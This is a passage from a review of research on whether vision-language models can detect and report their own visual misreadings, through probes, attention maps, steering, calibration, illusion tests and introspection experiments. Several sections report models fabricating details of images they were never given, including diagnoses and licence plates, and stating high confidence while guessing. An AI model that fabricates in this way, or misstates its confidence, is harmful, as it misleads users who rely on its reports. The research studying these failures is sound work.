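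The researchers get a probability for each of the five outcomes by multiplying the probes' outputs along the branches. If the probes give an 80 per cent chance of recognition, then a 50 per cent chance of a wrong answer, then a 70 per cent chance that the fact is unknown, "unknown fact" gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28 per cent. This method averaged 49.2 on the precision-recall measure, compared with 41.2 for a single classifier that chose among all five labels at once. An advantage of the tree is that each decision can use the activations that suit it.

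The predictions can also guide the choice of fix. When the tree predicted a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 repaired the picture. For an unknown entity, GPT-5 named and described it. For an unrecallable fact, the VLM named the entity itself and GPT-5 only put that name into the question. For an unknown fact, GPT-5 supplied relevant information. When the VLM answered again, its accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, for example from 6.3 to 45.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL on iNaturalist. In most settings the largest share of the gain came from the unknown-fact branch, where GPT-5 supplied knowledge that the VLM lacked, so the gains reflect both the diagnosis and a stronger model's help.

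Vo and colleagues caution that the labels describe the model's behaviour, not the cause of an error. The yes-or-no questions may mislabel some cases, and naming the entity may not fully separate a missing fact from a failure to retrieve it. For an error record, the recognition probe can serve as a monitor that signals when the model has probably misread the main object, but it can't show where the object is or what the model took it for.

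### Attention to the right place

A model's attention weights offer a candidate for the region. In each layer, the network updates a token by drawing on the tokens before it, and the attention weights set how much each of them contributes:

weight of token j = softmax over j of (q · k_j / √d)

Here q is a list of d numbers computed from the current token, k_j is a similar list for token j, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each image token corresponds to a square of the picture, so the weights on the image tokens form a map.

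*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such maps with boxes people had drawn around the part of each image that answers the question. Most attention went to the text in the early layers, but in the deeper layers, image tokens inside the boxes received far more attention than those outside, even when the model's answer was wrong. In one case, the model invented a link between the words "Logitech" and "nano receiver" while its attention was on the correct part of the picture.

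To measure how well attention finds the evidence, the researchers used about 100 annotated examples to choose the best tenth of each model's layers. They then calculated how often a random square inside the box received more attention than a random square outside it. For six models, this happened 79 to 85 per cent of the time, counting right and wrong answers together.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same pattern for counting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B often miscounted the legs of an animal altered to have three, or the elements of altered flags and car logos, even though its last-layer attention fell on the relevant details.

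Attention does not show which answers are wrong. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 failures of LLaVA-1.5, mostly on questions about whether an object was present. In about 15 per cent of them, attention was tightly concentrated on the right object, such as a chair, but the model still denied that it was there. In about 22 per cent of correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. How concentrated the attention was had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right.

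A system could therefore use attention to fill in the region field once something else had revealed the error. The field would hold the place the answer should have depended on. This is often the place the model misread, but an attention map from the deep layers cannot confirm this.

### Decoding image tokens into words

The assigned interpretation is the easiest field to fill, because the model writes it in its answer. The harder task is to connect the word with a region and check whether the region supports it. For this, researchers use the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the one that turns activations into word probabilities, to activations from an earlier layer:

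p(words) = softmax(W h)

The list h holds the activations of one token at that layer, and W is the table of weights the model normally uses to choose its next word. When h comes from an image token, the result ranks words for one square of the picture, although nobody trained the model to produce words there. *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) used this method to locate objects in images, and found that the probabilities differed between objects that were present and objects the model had hallucinated.

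*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined the logit lens with attention to compare the real and hallucinated objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned when describing 500 photographs. Both kinds drew about the same amount of attention to the image in layers 20 to 27, where such attention was strongest, but the decoded words differed. When the model correctly wrote "suitcase", the squares with the most attention decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it wrote "cell phone" about a picture without one, attention fell on a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to anything like a phone.

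The detector takes the three image tokens with the most attention and decodes each into its most likely word. It flags the object the model named if none of these words is close in meaning to the model's word for it. Its precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.80. A method that measured only the amount of attention had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.72, and one based on the model's uncertainty did worse on both.

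The researchers also covered the squares that received the most attention and had the model describe the picture again. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared. These typically came from ambiguous patches, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model had called a bowl. The other third remained in the description, and attention moved elsewhere. For instance, a model might write "microwave" about any kitchen because the two words often occur together. These proportions are approximate, since changing part of an image can alter a long description for unrelated reasons.

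This test addresses a problem with object hallucinations, which may have no region at all. If covering the patch removes the bowl, the system has grounds to enter the patch as the region. If the microwave survives, the field should stay empty. For the cell phone, the detector's output would support this record:

```
region:    blurry patch on the ground
assigned:  "cell phone"
correct:   unknown, probably not a cell phone
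```

Wang and colleagues found that for hallucinations like the microwave, the squares receiving attention often decoded to objects that were in the picture. They therefore blended the decoded words into the model's next-word scores for these hallucinations, and used the covered image only for the other type. Together, the two remedies lowered the share of sentences with a hallucinated object from 49.8 to 26.8 per cent.

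### A blue banana and a wrong count

A system's activations would be most useful for helping it report the correct interpretation of what it misread. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found that VLMs often scored no better than chance on six visual tasks, such as choosing which of four points in one image matches a marked point in another. The models' vision encoders had the information needed to do well. Probes recovered it with similar accuracy at every later layer, so the language model was not losing it. Retraining the language model had more potential to close the gap than retraining any other part of the VLM, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the language model makes poor use of what the encoder supplies.

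*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on 493 pictures, each of an object in an unusual colour, such as a blue banana. The smallest InternVL2 model favoured the usual colour for 212 of them. In all ten models, probes could identify the colour in the picture from activations a tenth of the way through the network. They scored above 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and above 0.99 by halfway. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to give the right colour or the wrong one.

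The strength of the internal signal was therefore useless for predicting errors, scoring 0.528 on the same scale. The useful predictor was how far the visible colour led the usual one in the model's final scores. To detect this kind of misreading internally, a system would have to compare the colour in the activations with the colour in the answer. If they conflicted, as with "blue" and "yellow", the system could also use them as candidates for two fields of the record.

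Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such cases are in ordinary photographs. They asked two VLMs about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 images. For each image token on the object, they used the logit lens to rank the possible answers, then computed the share of wrong answers that ranked below the right one. If the right answer was "red" and it ranked above nine of ten other colours, the score was 0.9. They used a probe to combine the scores from all layers, and checked the model's attention to test whether it had located the object. They found evidence for the right answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's.

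Since their probe makes mistakes too, the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. The probe should find nothing in many of the remaining 1 − μ, so:

share with nothing found ≥ (1 − μ) × (rate at which the probe finds nothing when the evidence is missing)

Nobody can measure that last rate directly. The researchers added noise to the object in each image and assumed that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it does after the noise. This gives:

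μ ≥ 1 − (share with nothing found) / (share with nothing found after noise)

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6 per cent of errors. The published bound of 77.5 per cent implies that this share rose to about 69 per cent after noise was added (1 − 0.156 / 0.693 = 0.775). The bound for Qwen was 61.0 per cent.

The probe that produced these percentages received the right answer and the object's location from the dataset, and tested whether the activations supported that answer. A system that had misread a traffic light would not have the right colour to test, so it would have to score every colour and pick one, which is harder. It could therefore not necessarily correct 60 or 80 per cent of its errors by examining its own activations.

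Counting experiments come closer to what an error record requires. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, gave four VLMs simple pictures of one to nine objects, as well as real photographs. From the same activations, they trained one probe to predict the true number and another to predict the number that the model would state. At run time neither probe needs the right answer. If they disagree, the system can flag an error and fill in two fields at once, as in this invented case:

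```
region:    whole image
assigned:  "6 circles"
correct:   7 circles
```

On the simple pictures, most types of probe had F1 scores above 0.8 for both the true count and the count the model stated. The probes could read the true count from earlier layers than the stated one. Detectors built on these activations found nearly all the errors of the two InternVL2 models but did less well with the Qwen3-VL models, which made fewer errors to train the detectors on. Asking a model to recount only when a detector flagged its answer raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points.

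However, a probe can score highly on the true count just by predicting the model's answer. If the model counts correctly 95 per cent of the time, such a probe will match the true count equally often. Only a probe's accuracy on the model's errors can show whether it recovers something the answer missed. The detectors' success suggests that the probe often did, at least for tidy pictures like those in its training set.

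### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can succeed by learning something other than what the researchers meant to test. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on diagrams of coloured shapes joined by arrows. Some probes predicted the colour of the shape labelled A by outputting whichever colour was in their own square of the image, without identifying A. The researchers prevented this by adding diagrams with no A, where the correct output was "absent". After this change, probes could still read an arrow's direction at better than chance, while Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about it correctly 53.9 per cent of the time (guessing would score 50 per cent).

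A probe may also be given information that the model has to find for itself. In *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B had to match a marked squiggle in one picture with an identical squiggle among four in another, and it chose correctly 41 per cent of the time. A method that compared the activations at the right places in both pictures was correct every time, but the model had to find those places itself. The method was already almost perfect on the vision encoder's output, because the squiggles were pixel-for-pixel copies. A fairer probe, which received only the activations at the position where the model produces its answer, was correct 64 per cent of the time. The 23-point gap between this probe and the model's answers is still large, and adjusting for the model's preference for certain answer letters did not remove it.

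Even when a fair probe finds the information, later layers may not use it, much as Uber's path prediction did not use labels the car had stored. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the activations

The most direct test is to remove the information that the probe reads. If the model relies on that information, removing it should lower accuracy and strengthening it should raise accuracy. Zhang did both with the squiggles, at the layer where the probe worked best, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. As a check, Zhang also pushed the same activations towards an answer letter the model had not chosen. This switched 2.8 to 3.8 per cent of the answers, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for random pushes of the same size. Changes at that layer could therefore affect the answer,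 though they seldom did. The signal that the probe read apparently had no effect on the model's answers.

Another test is to swap activations between two images. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues gave models an image of a blue banana and replaced the activations at one layer with those from an image of a yellow banana. When they replaced the activations of all tokens, 60 to 84 per cent of the answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last token's activations, the standard method for text models, changed at most 1 per cent. Nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. This shows that the models use colour information from those tokens when they answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about the failures, because the experiment removed "blue" only from models that were using it and did not test whether adding it would correct a wrong answer.

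Steering, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction, comes closer to correcting the error. El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed the activations from the model's wrong count towards the true one, along a direction taken from their probe. Accuracy rose on all four sets of simple pictures, while random pushes lowered it, so the direction can influence the answer. But the researchers had to know the true count to choose the direction, and the push might produce the right number even in a model that had never computed it for that picture.

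Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed the average difference between activations for unusual and ordinary colours, then added it to the activations for every image, regardless of the answer. InternVL2's accuracy, for example, rose from 83.6 to 87.0 per cent on 293 pictures, with 16 answers corrected and 6 made wrong. Most of the model's roughly 48 original errors remained, although the colour was readable throughout.

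Directing the model's attention to part of an image avoids giving it the answer. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object in question, which corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where their probe had found evidence for the right answer and 12 per cent of those where it had not. This is good evidence that the probe detects something the model can use, at least some of the time. Liu and colleagues instead darkened the parts of the image that received little attention and asked again. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models, whereas telling the models to look at the evidence changed it by less than a point. Four of the eight used an attention map from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, but the other four still gained 5.5 points on average, so the result does not depend on using another model's map.

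Whether information reaches the answer can depend on the layer and on the wording of the prompt. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten VLMs which quarter of a picture an object was in. In the activations at the object's name in the question, they replaced the pattern typical of one quarter with that of another. In early layers this had almost no effect on the answer, although the pattern was already there. In later layers it shifted the answer in every model. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt nearly eliminated the effect on the next word in eight of the ten models, but a prompt to describe where the object was visible preserved it in all ten. With the step-by-step prompt, however, the next word need not be the answer. When Wang and Xu tested three models at the point where they gave their answer, the change again pushed the answer towards the new quarter.

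The right repair therefore depends on where the information stops. When Zhang's models had to match parts of different objects of the same kind, such as two animals, the image tokens contained the correspondence, but it never reached the position where the model produces its answer. A small set of attention heads compared the pictures, and training only those heads, 0.02 per cent of the model's weights, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. For the squiggles, the result of the comparison did reach that position but went unused, so a repair would have to change how the model uses it.

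All of these interventions measured the model's answer about the picture. That doesn't show whether the model can report a misreading, since a system can use information that it cannot report, as people do when they see depth in a stereoscope. To test this, researchers could take a model that has called a blue banana yellow, change the colour in its activations from blue to green while keeping "yellow" as its answer, and ask whether it misread anything. If its correction changed from "blue" to "green", and random changes of the same size had no such effect, the report would depend on the stored colour. A program could fill in an error record by probing the model's activations without passing this test, because the model itself would not need access to the probes' results.

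## Can vision-language models say in words that they misread an image?

Most VLM users cannot inspect the model's activations, so they can learn of a misreading only from what the model writes. The model might write that the picture is too dark to judge, that it is 60 per cent sure, that its last answer was wrong, or that one line only looks longer than another. Researchers have tested all four kinds of report.

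### Saying that the image is poor or missing

The finding that VLMs rarely flag degraded medical images, mentioned earlier, comes from *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025). Asking models to rate image quality does not solve the problem. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026), some models rated mammograms up to 31 per cent higher after the researchers corrupted them. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) reports that models became less accurate as medical images became more degraded, and that they systematically failed to judge their own performance on these images.

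These tests grade damage on arbitrary scales, which makes it hard to decide when a model should have objected. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, used simulated fog because its thickness has a physical unit. Visibility, V, is the distance at which the contrast of a black object falls to 2 per cent. For an object at distance z, the share of its light that reaches the camera is:

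t = e^(−3.912 × z / V)

If visibility is 20 metres, about 38 per cent of the light from an object 5 metres away gets through the fog, compared with 2 per cent from an object 20 metres away. Light scattered by the fog replaces the rest.

Fauzan and Surya added fog to up to 1,000 photographs, using another network's estimates of distance, and lowered the visibility in steps from 250 metres to 1.95 metres. They asked five small vision-language models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, to choose from four options what was inside a red box. The models' accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. At 1.95 metres they were guessing, yet four of the five still stated an average confidence between 61 and 100 per cent. The fog in a widely used set of robustness tests is too thin to reveal this, because it is equivalent to a visibility of 55 to 110 metres.

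The models did much better when the researchers added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". They began to choose it in slightly thinner fog than the fog that ruined their accuracy. When the extra option was "I don't know" instead, one model reached the halfway point only after visibility had fallen by another third. The models could therefore respond to the fog when the prompt included a suitably worded option, although their stated confidence did not reflect it. But these results are averages over many photographs, so they do not show that a model declined to answer about the particular photographs it would have got wrong.

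Sometimes there is no image, such as when an upload fails. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from questions in 20 categories and sent the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time without expressing any doubt. Adding instructions of the kind that evaluators often use raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. The invented details included licence plate numbers. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it gave more diagnoses of disease than normal findings and refusals combined. The diagnoses included melanoma and a heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

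A correct answer does not prove that a model used the image. Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six visual benchmarks when given only the questions. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average without any images.

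The prompt can change this behaviour. When Asadi and colleagues told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it was markedly less accurate than when the prompt let it assume there was an image. They suggest that an explicit request to guess makes the model more conservative. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that a probe can detect answers about absent images from the model's activations, even though the models' text gave no warning that the image was absent.

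An outside monitor can warn when an image lacks the evidence needed to answer a question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found that 14 VLMs answered without relevant visual evidence in 57.3 to 75.0 per cent of cases. Their detector uses a separate network to compare the question with patches of the image, and withholds the answer if the two do not match. It cut the rate to 7.5 per cent. Training can also teach the model itself to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so models are not corrected for answering anyway. After being trained to decline, the model stopped describing blank images, but it still answered some questions about a wrong image of the right kind, such as another scan, and it sometimes declined to answer about valid images.

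### Confidence in words

A number can express a VLM's doubt more precisely than a refusal can. Two such numbers are the probability the model assigns to its answer as it generates it and the confidence it states when asked. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the two on 100 photographs of food, with and without damage such as motion blur and glare. According to Fauzan and Surya's summary, stated confidence stayed nearly constant as the photographs got worse, while the probabilities still helped to detect errors. In Fauzan and Surya's own fog experiment, both numbers were far too high. At a visibility of 1.95 metres, the four overconfident models gave their chosen answers an average probability of 68 to 84 per cent, while guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

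For these small models, then, asking for a confidence score adds little to the probabilities, possibly because the score hardly depends on what the model has just written. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with visual mathematics problems in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*. The model described the image, reasoned about it, gave an answer and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers replaced one of the first three parts with a substantially different version and measured how much the model's probabilities for the eleven possible ratings changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted anything up to 0.1 as almost no change. The table shows how often the change was that small.

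| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | Same model after confidence training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The result in the first row could be reasonable, because the model still had the image and could have judged its answer from that, ignoring a bad description. The result in the last row is harder to justify, because the rating is supposed to be about the answer.

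Training meant to improve the ratings made them depend even less on the text. A larger version of the trained model had an expected calibration error of only 0.081. Yang and colleagues explain that a model can achieve such a low error by matching its ratings to the difficulty of the questions, without checking whether it has misread the image.

The training method, *VL-Calibration* (2026), has a feature that would be useful in a report of a misreading. The model rates its confidence in what it saw separately from its confidence in its reasoning, and a formula combines the two:

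combined confidence = 2 × seeing × reasoning / (seeing + reasoning)

If a model rates its seeing at 0.2 and its reasoning at 0.9, the combined score is about 0.33, close to the lower rating. The separate scores would also show a user that the doubt is about the image. This works only if the seeing score drops when the model misreads the image, and the results in the table give little reason to rely on that.

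Many VLMs also write phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" while they reason. Yang and colleagues found at least one such phrase in 22.5 per cent of the original model's responses and 57.2 per cent of the trained model's. They measured confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5 per cent of cases for the original model and 49.0 per cent for the trained one, and it did not fall systematically in either model. Confidence need not fall every time, since a model may recheck something and find that it was right. But if the phrases usually expressed real doubt and the ratings measured it, confidence should have fallen more often than it rose.

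### Asking for a second look

A user who suspects a misreading can ask the model to check its answer. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with more specific feedback. Over four rounds, a VLM received feedback on its previous response and wrote a new one. In the simplest version, the VLM was told only that its response might be wrong. In the others, a critic model marked the wrong words, marked them and named the type of error, or did both and explained what was wrong and how to correct it. The table gives accuracy on a set of visual questions and the share of image descriptions that contained a hallucination.

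| Feedback | Qwen3-VL-8B, correct answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, descriptions with a hallucination | LLaVA-1.5-7B, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| "May be wrong" | 76.8% | 64.4% | 33.3% |
| Wrong words marked | 77.6% | 53.1% | 30.4% |
| Type of error added | 79.4% | 54.2% | 28.3% |
| Explanation added | 81.2% | 52.9% | 20.5% |

On the questions, the bare warning gave Qwen about two thirds of the gain it got from the full explanation. On the descriptions, the warning made Qwen worse. The model mentioned slightly more of the objects in the pictures, but also more objects that were not there. A long description gives a model more opportunities to add new errors than a question with a short answer, which gives it only one thing to check. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MM-THEBench*, likewise found that self-reflection made reasoning models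 more robust but introduced additional hallucinations.

The critic's explanations greatly improved LLaVA's descriptions but barely improved Qwen's. The warning alone did not change LLaVA's scores, which suggests that LLaVA needed to know what to correct. Critics of this kind usually learn from examples of faulty responses. For instance, according to Shakarian, Critic-V's developers trained it on GPT-4o reasoning that they had deliberately degraded.

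Changing the image can also help. Liu and colleagues, for example, darkened the irrelevant parts of a picture. El-Shangiti and colleagues asked for a recount only when a detector had flagged the answer, so most correct answers were not rechecked.

Accuracy figures like those in the table can hide cases where the model took a second look and changed a right answer to a wrong one. A gain of eight points could mean that the model corrected eight answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or that it corrected fifteen and spoiled seven. Tests with visual illusions separate these effects better, because researchers can change the correct answer while keeping the picture much the same in appearance.

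### How it looks and how it is

McDermott's most capable robot could report that the stick appeared bent although it was straight. Well-known visual illusions may not test whether a VLM can do the same. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Many textbooks explain this figure, so a model can write that the lines "look different but are the same length" without comparing them.

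Ullman (2024) showed this in *The Illusion-Illusion* with pictures that only resemble illusions. One shows two circles that look different in size and really are. Another shows an ordinary duck instead of the famous drawing that can be read as a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini reported most of these pictures as illusions. When the prompt called the picture a visual illusion, they did so for all or nearly all of them. If a model writes that the two circles only seem different, it is reporting a misreading that never happened, and its correction is wrong.

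*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, January 2026) measured how much models' answers about visual illusions came from memory. The researchers tested 15 models on 27 illusions. They altered each figure so that the correct answer changed, for example by making one line actually longer. They also made versions of the original and altered figures without the elements that cause the illusion, such as arrowheads. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly both when asked whether the two things were the same and when asked whether they were different.

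| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Plain original | Plain altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5 seemed to see through the classic illusions but gave the same answers when the figures changed. To estimate the role of memory, the researchers divided its drop in accuracy on the illusions by its drop on the plain versions:

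(91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 ≈ 1.97

A ratio well above 1 means the familiar figure caused extra errors, which Sun and colleagues interpret as memory overriding the image. GPT-5 also missed about half of the differences in the plain versions, which contained no illusion, so memory was not its only problem. The ratio for Opus 4.1 was about 1. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals.

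In the same experiment, the researchers told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 percentage points on the altered figures but fell by 84 on the originals, because the instruction had made it switch from one habitual answer to another. Drawing alignment marks or measuring grids on the picture did not help much either, on average raising accuracy on the originals by 6.2 points and lowering it on the altered figures by 6.9.

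Weakening the misleading parts of the picture may work better than adding marks to it. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a different transformation for each type of illusion, such as isolating colours or extracting edges. With these transformations, special prompts and a majority vote over five answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.48 per cent on a challenge set of 630 images. That score is for the whole combination, and it depends on people having worked out beforehand what makes each type of illusion misleading.

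None of these tests asked separately how a figure looks and how it actually is. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both questions, with thinking mode on and off. The study collected 460,800 one-word answers about 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked about a physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Haiku did so 3 per cent of the time with thinking and 13 per cent without. When the prompt stated the true answer and then asked how the figure looked, the models gave the illusory answer 71 to 89 per cent of the time.

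That question was "Even so, which line looks longer?", which prompts the model to name one of the lines. Watanabe therefore also reversed the misleading elements so that the other line should look longer to a person. If a model chose a line regardless of the illusion, its choices would match the illusion half the time. With thinking on, 85 per cent of Sonnet's answers that named a side matched the illusion, including all of those for the Müller-Lyer figure. Haiku without thinking matched it 55 per cent of the time, close to chance.

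For other figures, the models evidently answered from memory. In the Kanizsa triangle, people see an illusory triangle between three discs with wedges cut out of them. If the wedges face outwards, people see no triangle, but the models still reported one in 90 to 100 per cent of their answers. The "rotating snakes" are a still pattern that seems to turn. The models also reported movement in a version that looks still to people, so they seem to have recognised the pattern and recalled its effect. Yet when asked which way the real illusion seemed to turn, Sonnet with thinking almost always gave the direction predicted from the pattern's light and dark bands, so memory and the details of a drawing can both contribute to the same report.

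Watanabe also tested whether a false statement could override the image. The prompt claimed that one of two equal lines was slightly longer and asked which looked longer. On plain drawings, when Sonnet named a side, it chose the stated one 84 per cent of the time. On the illusions, depending on the model and setting, 81 to 87 per cent of the answers that named a side matched the illusion rather than the statement. Sonnet is therefore easier to mislead about a figure's appearance when no illusion makes one line look longer.

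For many illusions, Sonnet 5.5 can thus report both how the figure looks and how it actually is. Whether this counts as reporting a misreading depends on whether "looks longer" describes how the lines look to Sonnet or to people. McDermott's robot first had a visual output of "bent" and then rejected it, whereas Sonnet answered the factual question correctly and may never have misread the lines. It may have learned to predict how people describe such figures, and Watanabe says that the data cannot separate this from a bias in the model's own vision. The two questions also came in separate conversations, so Sonnet never had to give both the appearance and the fact in one answer. The study also did not repeat the test that GPT-5 failed, because the study's drawings with real differences in size had no misleading elements.

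### Benchmarks that ask where the error is

Ordinary misreadings allow a more direct test, in which a model looks for errors in a written response to an image. *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,155 such responses with the wrong words marked. It covers six types of perception error, such as a wrong object, colour or piece of text, and six types of reasoning error, such as a faulty calculation. The model puts tags around the words it judges wrong. A tagged passage matches a marked one if the words they share make up at least half of all the words covered by either.

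In the researchers' example, a response lists a cup, a spoon and a plate, and the correct marks are on "cup" and "plate". A model marks only "a plate". This shares one word out of two with "plate", which is just enough for a match. The F1 score is therefore:

F1 = 2 × matches / (model's marks + correct marks) = 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.67

GPT-4o scored highest among the general-purpose models, averaging 40.59 per cent. Jin and colleagues later tested newer models on most of the benchmark, using a revised measure. Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.6 per cent, GPT-5 scored 40.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4. Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B further to make a critic, HalluScope-8B, which scored 57.6 per cent. Training could therefore fix much of the original model's difficulty, although the training labels came from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro.

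Perception errors were harder to find than reasoning errors. HalluScope-8B scored about 44 and 45 per cent on the two sets of responses about everyday photographs, and 67 and 74 per cent on the two sets of mathematics problems. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Cai and colleagues created the mathematical errors by altering correct solutions, and such errors may stand out more than natural ones. *MIRAGE* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the work on missing images, also separates perception errors from reasoning errors.

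Other benchmarks require more detail. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), which tests models as detectors of errors in captions, distinguishes a wrong location from a wrong direction. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which systems estimate, for every character of a response, the probability that it belongs to an error. The systems must also assign each error to a category, such as inventing something not in the image, describing a visible thing incorrectly or miscounting.

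*ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full error record because its task also requires the correct wording. If a caption wrongly mentions books in a delivery truck that holds containers and boxes, the system should mark "books", classify the error as a wrong object and write "containers and boxes". The paper's own system reached an F1 score of 45.2 per cent for finding and classifying errors, against 29.4 per cent for GPT-4o. However, every system also receives a detailed caption written by a person. GPT-4o scored 27.0 per cent without the images, only 2.4 points less than with them, so it could have found most of these errors by comparing the two texts. In McDermott's terms, people had already supplied most of the information for the third part of the record.

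The table compares what four of these tasks require.

| Task | Region of the image | Wrong words | Correct reading | Type or cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHALO | No | Yes | No | Not scored |
| SHROOM-Visions | No | Yes, with probabilities | No | Five categories |
| HalluScope | No | Yes | In the explanation | Twelve types and an explanation |
| ZINA | No | Yes | Yes, with a human caption as help | Six types |

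All four tasks require the model to mark errors in the text, but not to locate what was misread in the image. If a caption mentions "a red car" and the picture contains several cars, marking "red" does not show which car the model misread. The tasks also don't require the response being examined to be the model's own, so a model could do well on all of them as a critic of other models and still be unable to report what it had just misread.

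A test of the full record would have a model describe an image and then list its errors, giving for each one a box around the misread region, the words it had used and the correct reading. The test would also have to include descriptions without errors. Otherwise a model could score well by claiming an error every time, much as the models in Ullman's experiment reported illusions in pictures of ordinary ducks.

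## Can a model tell what it saw from what was put into its activations?

Anyone with the picture can check a VLM's description of it, but a model's report about its own processing is harder to check because nobody knows beforehand what the activations represent. In concept injection, researchers get around this by adding a direction that represents a concept, such as "bread", to the model's activations. They then ask whether the model notices anything and compare its answer with what they added.

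With images, the same method can test whether a model tracks where its content comes from. If the picture shows a zebra and researchers add "pizza" to the activations, the model should report seeing only the zebra, even if it also mentions pizza. Reality monitoring is the psychological term for the ability to tell perceived content from internally generated content. Some object hallucinations may be failures of this ability, as when a model reports seeing a fork beside a plate only because it expects one there.

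### Adding a concept to the activations

To get a direction for "bread", researchers give the model a request such as "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before the answer starts. They then subtract the average activations for the same request about many other words. The result, v, is a list of numbers that reflects what is particular to bread. During the test, they change a token's activations h at that layer to:

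h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how much of v is added to h. If h starts with 3 and 1, v starts with 0.5 and −1, and α is 2, then h′ starts with 4 and −1. The remaining layers process h′ as though the model had computed it.

The added direction also steers the model towards writing about bread, whatever the question, so a model that answers "bread" may not have noticed anything. Lindsey's text-only study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), therefore used a stricter test. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To pass, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

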